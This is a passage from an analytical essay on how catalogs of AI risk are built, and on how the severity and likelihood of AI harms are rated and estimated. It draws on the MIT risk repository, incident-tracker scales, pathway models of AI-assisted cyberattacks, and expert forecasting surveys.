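The choice of sources also influences the MIT list. Slattery and colleagues note that few of their documents come from the most influential AI companies, with Google DeepMind and ByteDance among the exceptions. The edition with 65 documents includes three taxonomies with the same lead author, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, so a subject that appears in all three is counted three times in a tally of documents that mention it. The same edition includes a document that deals only with multi-agent risks, although the team's rules exclude documents confined to one category of risk. The team may have judged the subject broad enough to qualify.

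The team also chose Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models as the starting point for its domains, partly because researchers cite it so often. Many entries didn't fit any of that taxonomy's six areas, most often entries about unsafe or failing AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and races between developers, so the team expanded the taxonomy to cover them. The final domains therefore differ from Weidinger's, but Slattery and colleagues concede that beginning from an existing framework creates a particular "lens". A team that began with a taxonomy of military risks would presumably have chosen different domains.

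How a catalog groups risks affects which ones stand out. Uuk and colleagues split cyber warfare and weapons between two of their 13 categories, with cyber warfare under "Security" and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under "Warfare". The MIT team puts cyberattacks and weapons together in one of its 24 subdomains. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such groupings may have masked important distinctions. This subdomain, for example, covers both national programs to build autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. The experiments on categories suggest that readers may give a danger more weight when it has two headings. Even alphabetical order depends on the compiler's choice of words. "Warfare" comes last among the 13 categories, but it would have come first if Uuk and colleagues had called it "Armed conflict".

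A catalog that keeps its sources' own categories can still divide some risks more finely than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added about 600 risk categories from nine documents in April 2025, and about 200 from another nine in December. The team could even this out by merging similar entries, but then it would have to judge which differences between them matter.

Curators can reply that readers can at least inspect a rule for selecting documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer screens each suggested document against published criteria, and the team keeps a public record of what it includes and excludes. Between March and December 2025, people recommended 78 documents and the team accepted nine. The team applies the same criteria whether or not its members find a document's risks alarming. This procedural neutrality is worth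 having, even though people with their own opinions chose the criteria. Readers can also inspect a rating if the raters publish their reasons beside their numbers.

Curators can't be completely neutral, but it doesn't follow that they might as well rank risks. A curator who ranks weapons first steers readers more directly than one who lists weapons under two headings, and a mistaken ranking will probably do more damage. Critics who point out that every list has some slant still need to show that a curator's ratings would be better than the ones readers would otherwise come up with.

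Curators who decline to rank risks leave every order open, including one in which a single entry outweighs all the rest. Declining to rank does not commit them to the view that all entries matter equally, which is itself a ranking, with every entry tied, and a strange one. If all 1,725 entries mattered equally, an author who split "privacy" into leaks and surveillance would make privacy twice as important without anything in the world having changed.

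Because the curators don't rank the risks, a reader who has to divide a budget among them must rank them herself, even if she ranks them all equally. That works well for a bank that knows its own systems far better than MIT does, but much less well for a newcomer. Yet when Slattery explained in 2024 why the team had built the Repository, the first purpose he gave was to provide an overview for people new to the field.

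## What it takes to rate severity

Anyone who fills in a severity column for that newcomer has to make several choices that the finished rating won't show. An expert whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave an example from medicine. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups. Patients in those groups are then less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting for one. The expert supposed that this kills dozens to hundreds of people a year, and asked what a rater should compare those deaths with.

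### What to count

Without the formula, doctors might need an expensive blood test that these same patients' insurance wouldn't cover, so some of them would die anyway. And a kidney that one patient doesn't get presumably goes to another. A rater may therefore get hundreds of deaths by counting only the patients harmed, or almost none after subtracting the lives saved, and in the second case may decide that the main harm is discrimination. The expert had the same question about money, since biased software can cost some companies a lot and enrich others.

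The rating also depends on whether the rater adds deaths together, and over what period. Suppose 60 patients die this way each year. The rater could count one death per case, 60 in a year or 300 in five years. On the scale the MIT team used, 1 to 99 deaths are "substantial" and 100 or more are "severe", so the same formula would be rated "substantial" over one year and "severe" over five.

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because a shorter one might have tied experts too closely to what AI can do now, and ten or fifteen years would have added a lot of uncertainty. But in their question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces beside the results, they asked only how likely each level of harm was "to occur" in that time, without specifying whether to add up a harm that recurs every year. Another expert thought it would be hard to keep losses from biased AI decisions under $20 billion a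 year, even with practical safeguards. A loss of $20 billion is far below the $100 billion at which the team's "catastrophic" level begins, but five years of such losses would reach it.

Raters also have to decide whose harm counts. Abercrombie and colleagues list individuals, groups, communities, organizations, societies and ecosystems among those that AI can harm. A hospital that puts the kidney formula in its own risk register might count harm to its own patients and the cost of being sued. A health ministry would count harm to patients everywhere and might give little weight to which hospital bears the legal costs.

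Finally, a rating assumes some set of safeguards. In the survey's "business as usual" scenario, organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks, so existing safeguards stay in place. The other scenario assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The team kept that description short because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have swayed the experts without meaning much to them. The team concedes that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. For the kidney formula, one expert might picture hospitals testing its accuracy for every group of patients, while another might picture a warning in the manual.

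### The CSET framework

Both scales discussed below build on a framework that doesn't rate severity. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, after a year of classifying about 100 reported incidents. Under their definition, an AI harm requires an entity (a person, place or thing) that experiences actual or potential harm, and a direct link between that harm and the behavior of an AI system. The link holds only if the harm wouldn't have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff hadn't applied the brakes after maintenance, so that crash doesn't qualify. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 does qualify, because the car's software had trouble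 recognizing jaywalkers as pedestrians.

The framework separates harm that happened from harm that could have happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the intersection is empty, the faulty software is still a "harm issue" because it might injure someone another day. A severity rating has to specify which of these it covers, because the same near miss could be rated as negligible for its outcome or as a death for what nearly happened.

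Hoffmann and Frase also divide harms into tangible ones, such as injury, financial loss and property damage, and intangible ones, such as discrimination and privacy violations. Their annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish soccer club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

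The framework left severity, and how widely a harm spreads, to future work. Hoffmann and Frase note that research on measuring both was continuing, in particular for intangible harm. Intangible harm seems likely to be difficult to rate, since people who can't agree that a harm occurred are unlikely to agree on how bad it was.

### The Incident Tracker's scale

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added levels to CSET's categories. It describes a tool that uses a language model to rate incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures and misuse. The model first summarizes the reports on an incident and lists the harms. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.

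The tool became the basis of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The Tracker now has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Arcola AI runs the language-model pipeline that applies them. Ten categories come from CSET's work, and the Tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader can't tell a small harm from no harm. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the Tracker covers 1,600 incidents.

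The scale rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events. The Tracker's own description gives labor displacement as an example. Suppose 10,000 firms each replace five workers with software, and each worker loses $40,000 in wages. The loss at each firm is $200,000, which is "minor" under the MIT survey's thresholds, but the combined loss is $2 billion, which is "severe". Most of these layoffs would probably never reach an incident database, because news outlets rarely report the loss of five jobs.

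Environmental harm has the same problem. Only one incident has ever scored above negligible for direct environmental damage, according to the severity page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The experts in the MIT survey were far more worried about environmental harm. These findings don't conflict, because the experts were considering whole categories of risk, which can include the electricity used by all the world's data centers even though that isn't an incident.

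Mylius's early spot-checks of the Tracker suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from what a human would give, with more errors in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. On the five-level scale for physical harm, a two-point difference separates a nonfatal injury from mass casualties.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal check. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is conventionally only "fair". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. This version weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a gap of three levels counts nine times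 as much as a gap of one. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus ratings. Several language models' ratings agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers' original ratings had agreed with each other.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because 0.31 is a low standard. The models also had an easier comparison, because they were compared with ratings that two people had discussed, which probably contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. But the low score may exaggerate how much the reviewers disagreed. Most incidents cause only a few of the ten kinds of harm, so most ratings were presumably "negligible", and kappa can be low when most ratings are the same, even if raters mostly agree. Ten incidents are too few to tell whether that happened here. The check also left out the three newer categories, and the project calls it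 a pilot for a larger study.

Narrower questions seem to produce better agreement. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested people and a language model on incidents involving injuries from autonomous vehicles and on incidents involving chatbots. On a related kappa statistic, pairs of human raters averaged 0.56 for the vehicle incidents and 0.68 for the chatbot incidents, and pairs of one human and the model averaged 0.69 and 0.81. The comparison with 0.31 is rough because the statistic isn't quite the same and there were at most six human pairs per topic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, had coders independently classify a sample of 150. They reached acceptable agreement on the category of harm but only moderate agreement on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

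### The MIT survey's rubric

For the 2026 survey, Saeri and colleagues adapted CSET's categories and Mylius's levels into a rubric that describes each severity level for each kind of harm. Five of its ten areas cover tangible harm to people's bodies, infrastructure, property, finances and the environment. The other five cover harmful content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. Four of the ten areas give a fair idea of the whole rubric.

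| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No violations, or minor ones | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1M | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
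| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1M to $100M | Systematic voter suppression | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100M to $10B | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to societal collapse of privacy |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100B to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

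"Lock-in" means an authoritarian regime that nobody can remove. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were instructed to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

The first draft of the team's survey set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud found that figure too low compared with the other levels. Some of the harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion a year by some estimates, so experts following the draft would have had to rate a typical year's losses as catastrophic. Work on global catastrophic risks also tends to set the threshold at $100 billion or higher.

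Saeri and colleagues raised the start of the level above "severe" to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. One expert might rate it "severe" and another might choose the level above. Property damage has the same gap. The team considered adding a sixth level but decided that the extra precision wasn't worth the extra effort for the experts. They could have closed the gap without a new level by extending "severe" to $100 billion. The top of that range would have been a thousand times the bottom. The "severe" range for deaths is already wider, running from 100 to 1 million, a factor of ten thousand.

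### A $150 billion loss and 900,000 deaths

The rubric would rate a market crash in which faulty trading software wiped out $150 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. But if a pathogen designed with AI killed 900,000 people, the rubric would rate the physical harm as only severe, the same level as an accident that killed 100.

An outbreak on that scale would almost certainly cost more than $100 billion. A rater who took this into account would still call it catastrophic, but because of the cost rather than the deaths.

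The thresholds imply a dollar value for a life, and that value changes between levels. "Substantial" begins at one death or $1 million, and "severe" at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate one death with $1 million. "Catastrophic" begins at about a million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. The draft's threshold of $10 billion would have made it $10,000. Raising the threshold made the scale more consistent, but matching the lower levels would have required $1 trillion. At $1 million per death, the outbreak is six times as bad as the crash.

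Telling experts to use the highest level from any column makes the columns interchangeable, even if the team meant the levels as broad bands and not as exchange rates. Some of the other equivalences are odder. A leak of data on 1.1 million people counts as severe, like the 900,000 deaths, and election interference counts as minor, like the loss of $10,000.

Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that authoritarian lock-in may belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than more than 1 million. They also note that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. So when two experts each give a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe, one may be thinking of a market crash and the other of a pandemic. The published figure averages such answers, so nobody can work out from it how many deaths the experts expected.

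### Separate scores or one scale

Mylius avoided part of this problem by claiming less for the Tracker's levels. He wrote that they are meant to compare harms within a category, and that he doesn't assert that a level means the same thing in different categories. The survey used a closely related scale to compare harms across categories, a use Mylius had disclaimed for his own scale.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical analysis of the Tracker's data, treats the kinds of harm as separate dimensions. It also treats the ratings as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3, but by an unknown amount. In the version of the data it uses, each of ten kinds of harm has three severity ratings, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm inferred from the reports. The resulting 30 ratings per incident keep much information that a single score would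 lose.

A single score based on the worst harm leaves out a lot of information. Hoffmann and Frase describe how the Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud. The system pushed many of them into debt, and it disproportionately singled out immigrants because it treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Under the highest-level rule, the less severe of these harms doesn't affect the rating, whereas separate scores show both.

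But readers often can't tell from separate scores which risk is worse. If one risk scores higher on deaths and another on privacy, ranking them requires a judgment about how much privacy matters compared with deaths. Without that judgment, a reader can rank two risks only if one is at least as bad as the other in every category, which will be rare with ten categories.

The main argument for a common scale is that it lets people see trade-offs between money and lives and object to them. A ministry that has to choose between a program against fraud and a program against bioweapons makes such a trade-off whether or not anyone writes it down. Because the MIT team published its thresholds, for instance, anyone can calculate the $100,000 per death they imply. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a framework for assessing AI risk from incident data, also aims to compare and rank the severity of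 different harms in a principled way, and it records the kind of harm and who suffered it.

Deaths and money can probably share a scale if its designers keep the exchange rate between them steady. Many people will dislike any particular rate, but they can agree on what it means. Rights and democratic norms are harder to rate because they have no natural unit. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, but don't answer. They suggest a separate Delphi study, in which experts would try to agree on the thresholds before rating any risks. Such a study could show where on the scale a group of experts would put voter suppression and how far they disagree, but not that they were right. There is also no obvious reason why AI experts in particular should decide.

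Separate scores also let readers apply their own weights, but they take more work to collect. The survey's experts already rated severity under two scenarios, as well as vulnerability and responsibility. Rating severity separately for ten kinds of harm would have required ten times as many severity questions.

### Animals and AI systems

The rubric has no column for harm to animals. Animals appear only under environmental damage, where endangering a species is rated substantial and wiping one out is rated severe. An automated farming system that made millions of chickens suffer wouldn't endanger the species, so a rater would have no obvious place to record the suffering. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably undercounts such risks.

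For harm to AI systems, experts in the survey were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. They understandably had trouble with this, since the higher levels in that column depend partly on how many people lose their rights. If a company runs a million copies of one model and mistreats all of them, a rater would have to decide whether that is one victim or a million.

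CSET's definition of an entity is broad enough to cover a cow or a chatbot, but its suggested categories would probably record harm to either as damage to property or the environment. Adding a column for animal suffering would be fairly simple, since few people doubt that animals can suffer. For a column on AI systems, raters would also have to judge whether those systems can be harmed at all. A survey could ask how likely it is that they can, and then how bad their treatment would be if so. If the survey combined these questions, a low rating might come from someone who thinks software can't suffer, or from someone who thinks it can but expects companies to treat it well.

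## What it takes to estimate likelihood

Most catalog entries can't be given a probability as written, because few describe an event that will clearly have happened or not by a given date. AI companies and governments already compete, for example, so a reader who wants to know how likely "competitive dynamics" are to cause serious harm first has to write a more precise question.

### Turning a heading into a question

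Someone estimating likelihood first needs an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a distinction from international standards between a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event (a change in circumstances) and the event's consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard might be an AI model with knowledge of how to make them, the event the release of a pathogen, and the consequence mass injury and death. A race between developers is a hazard that could lead to many different events. For example, a leading developer might release a model without finishing the safety tests it had promised, and criminals might then use the model in a cyberattack.

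To estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model's help, forecasters need a threshold for harm, such as $10 billion in losses from a single attack. Without one, a teenager defacing a school website would count. They also need a deadline, such as the end of 2030, because even an unlikely event will probably happen eventually. Finally, they need an assumption about safeguards, for instance that the laws and company policies of October 2026 stay in force and nobody adds new ones. They would still have to agree on who decides whether the model made a difference to the attack, but they could then estimate a probability and later check whether the event happened.

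These choices can change the answer greatly, so a question about "AI disaster" that sets no threshold could get very different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and other forecasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median for the same date was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses.

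A likelihood estimate also depends on the unit it covers, such as one conversation or a year of use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that even a 40% chance of rain is ambiguous until the forecaster defines the event. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations. The probability of harm is tiny for one conversation, but if the chatbot has 10 million conversations a year, at least one case in that year is almost certain. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would presumably prefer to report the per-conversation figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of maneuver "risk hacking" and note that the European Commission has not yet set out a method for calculating risk under the Act.

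The question about the cyberattack no longer mentions a race. To estimate the effect of a race, the reader can ask the question twice, once assuming that the developer has a close rival and once assuming that it has a comfortable lead. The difference between the two probabilities is the estimate for competitive dynamics. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar with the pace of AI progress, which is why its experts gave both 1% and 5% for the catastrophe by 2050. Rapid progress seems to add about four percentage points, although people who imagine rapid progress may also imagine other changes.

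### Counting incidents

For harms that already happen often, the obvious source is a count of past cases, which is how insurers estimate the risk of car accidents. But most AI incident databases depend on news reports, and their counts mix three quantities that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to separate:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share recorded.

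If the number of reported AI incidents goes from 100 to 200 in a year, people may be using AI twice as much, AI may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may be twice as interested in reporting incidents.

Changes in reporting can easily outweigh the other two. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, warns that incident data typically reflect reporting behavior more than how often incidents occur. The bias also varies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents, incidents draw more reports when public attention surges and fewer once they become routine, and the second effect is probably much larger. These databases also tend to miss slow harms, which according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* include children's growing dependence on chatbots.

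One case study from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* shows how misleading a raw count can be. The framework's questions all have the form "Among [subjects] that [are exposed], how many [harms] per [period]?" Here the researchers set out to count conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two fully matching incidents in 2024, covering two cases, and 12 in 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Chatbots almost certainly didn't become thousands of times more dangerous in a year. Nearly all of the increase must come from three entries that each describe many cases at once, one of which draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

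The researchers therefore prefer trends to totals. If a database captures 5% of cases every year, its total is one-twentieth of the true number, but its growth rate is right. The trend is reliable only if that share stays about the same, which it obviously didn't in the self-harm data. The researchers turn to experts when direct and indirect measurements both fail, and give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

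Counts of past incidents are least useful for estimating the likelihood of harms that haven't happened. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in past AI deaths would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but the trend would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about. Even for current AI, the record is short. Nearly four years have passed since the launch of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe that killed a million people. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 50% every year, four years without one would still happen one time in 16, so the record is weak evidence against even absurdly high probabilities.

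### Multiplying the steps of a pathway

Another approach is to break an unprecedented event into steps, some of which have precedents. Someone estimates the probability of each step, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

P(all steps) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Here is the cyberattack by the end of 2030, with invented numbers.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Low | Best guess | High |
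|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer releases a model without finishing its promised tests | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The model can help with a major cyberattack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Criminals use it in one before the developer stops them | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The attack causes at least $10 billion in losses | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| All four | 0.00002 | 0.0012 | 0.072 |

The best guess is 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. The estimate falls to 1 in 50,000 if every step is at its low value and rises to about 1 in 14 if every step is at its high value. That is a 3,600-fold range, compared with a 25-fold range for the least certain step.

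That overstates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, because four guesses are unlikely to be too high all at once. Each range in the table runs from the best guess divided by some factor to the best guess multiplied by it, and the factors are 2, 2, 3 and 5. If each range covers 95% of the rater's belief, spread as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor u is roughly given by

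ln u = √((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 2.18,

so u is about 8.9. The range is then 0.014% to 1.1%, which is still about 80-fold. But the errors may well not be independent. A rater who is too pessimistic about developers may also be too pessimistic about criminals, and the range then widens toward the full 3,600-fold.

The average of this distribution is about 0.22%, nearly twice the best guess, because the high values pull it up. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that such averages mislead when estimates of the steps span several orders of magnitude. His estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI averaged about 1.6%, but he preferred to stress that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That describes his uncertainty fairly, but expected harm still depends on the average, as it did for the four invented risks.

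The same pathway can be used to estimate how much competitive dynamics add to the risk. Suppose that without a close rival, the chance that the developer skips its tests would be 0.1 instead of 0.4, and nothing else would change. The total would fall from 0.12% to 0.03%, so the race adds 0.09 percentage points. This estimate covers only one route from a race to one kind of harm. An estimate for the whole subdomain would need to combine many such pathways without counting the same disaster twice.

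Conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. A rater who estimates the third step without assuming the second will give too low a number, because criminals are much more likely to use a model that is good at hacking. Writing out the steps can still be useful before anyone agrees on numbers. Chin maps pathways without probabilities to show where someone could intervene. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, building a model helps people find gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks that a threat has to pass through.

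### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

One of the most detailed published models of this kind comes from SaferAI, which works on managing AI risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They started with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve particular hacking tasks from two benchmarks.

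They published the full baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. To find the number of attackers, they assumed about 700 criminal affiliates of the main ransomware services. They took 200 of these to be groups of roughly ten people, of which 40% target companies of the right size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software vulnerability. That left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The rest is multiplication:

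10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% itself combines the success rates of the steps in a pathway. Several late steps, such as collecting the data, had success rates of 80% or 90%, but an attacker has to complete every step.

As a rough check, the researchers calculated what all ransomware groups would collect if every criminal earned as much as those in the model. They got about $600 million a year, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the baseline somewhat, but the check depends partly on the same assumed number of affiliates and doesn't test the estimates of what AI adds.

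Those estimates rest on judgment. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave a best guess and a range for each quantity, discussed their answers in an online workshop, and then estimated again. Because one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, the team consulted them only on the ransomware scenario. It also had a language model play five security specialists with different backgrounds for all nine scenarios. A program then drew random values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times and recorded the total each time.

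In the ransomware scenario with the best AI of late 2025, expected losses based on the simulated specialists' answers ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, excluding the top and bottom 5% of draws. The most likely value was $103 million, which can't be compared with the matching baseline figure because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses. The most likely values for the nine uncertain steps of an attack multiply to about 11%, but the most likely chance of success across the simulation was 1.6%, because the ranges are skewed and one low draw is enough to pull the product down.

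The human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated estimates of losses even fell when attackers got current AI. Murray and colleagues suggest this was partly because the language model treated AI tools as a hindrance to skilled attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. They don't recommend using the exact numbers for decisions.

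The output also isn't quite a likelihood, because the range describes uncertainty about average annual losses. The top 5% of draws are averages above $1.75 billion, which is different from a 5% chance of losing more than that in a single year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that some decision-makers would rather know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and that the model handles rare, extreme attacks poorly. The model also leaves out any new defenses that companies might adopt in response to AI.

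Cybercrime suits such a model because there is a record of past incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same general method to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Public incident data helped calibrate the cyber model, but the evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support even a minimum figure.

### Experts and forecasters

When there is too little data for either counts or pathways, estimates rest on judgment alone, and it matters who is asked. The best-known test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) explains that the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants had incentives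 to be accurate and to persuade each other.

The AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters' and specialists' answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall. Nobody knows yet whether people who forecast more accurately over a few years tend to hold particular views about extinction. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute lists this among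 the things it hopes to learn when more questions resolve in 2030.

The institute's newest results suggest that superforecasters do not consider AI safe, and that they disagree with experts mainly about the most extreme outcomes. In the survey it ran in May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of the smaller event, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, slightly higher than the experts' 62%. The public's median was 35%. Both superforecasters and experts thought that if the event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. The survey had different participants from the tournament and asked a different question, so the results are only loosely comparable.

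The same survey included questions that people can check sooner. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Researchers will be able to score forecasts like these within a few years, although the FBI's totals, like other incident counts, depend on how many victims report their losses.

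### Are probabilities of catastrophe too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore numbers like those from the tournament. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can supply one for these estimates. They don't claim that giving a probability to a unique event is meaningless.

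They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a skeptic. The first is to use a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers have data on millions of accidents. For human extinction from AI, the candidates are events such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, which provide very little evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. The second is to use an accepted theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government.

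That leaves the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue can't help with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first reports it, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets a forecast ten thousand times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and their scores are very close. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

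Those numbers depend on mixing the rare events in with all the others. Suppose someone tests the second forecaster on 500 independent questions, all about one-in-a-million events. If the forecasts of 1% were right, about five of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be under 1%. Almost certainly none will happen. People can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare events, but they can't find 500 independent questions that resemble the end of humanity, because the reference class is missing.

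Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later brought together 22 specialists and forecasters who disagreed about the danger. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from worldviews that go well beyond AI.

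One of their readers raised another difficulty in a comment on the essay. A probability of catastrophe assumes some level of effort at prevention. It is easy to imagine no such effort for asteroids but not for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A forecaster can address part of this problem by specifying which safeguards the estimate assumes.

Another reader replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a claim about probability, and it has no better reference class than the claims they reject. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

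A government can't avoid the issue by refusing to estimate. Suppose a measure costs C and would cut the chance of a disaster by a fraction r, and the disaster would cost L. Judged by expected cost alone, the measure is worthwhile if the probability of the disaster is higher than

p* = C / (r × L).

A government that rejects the measure on these grounds is acting as if the probability were lower than p*, even if no one has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit other people's freedom. That may well be right, particularly when the costs fall on people who don't accept the estimate. But it is a political principle, and it would apply to a well-supported estimate of 1% as much as to a guess.

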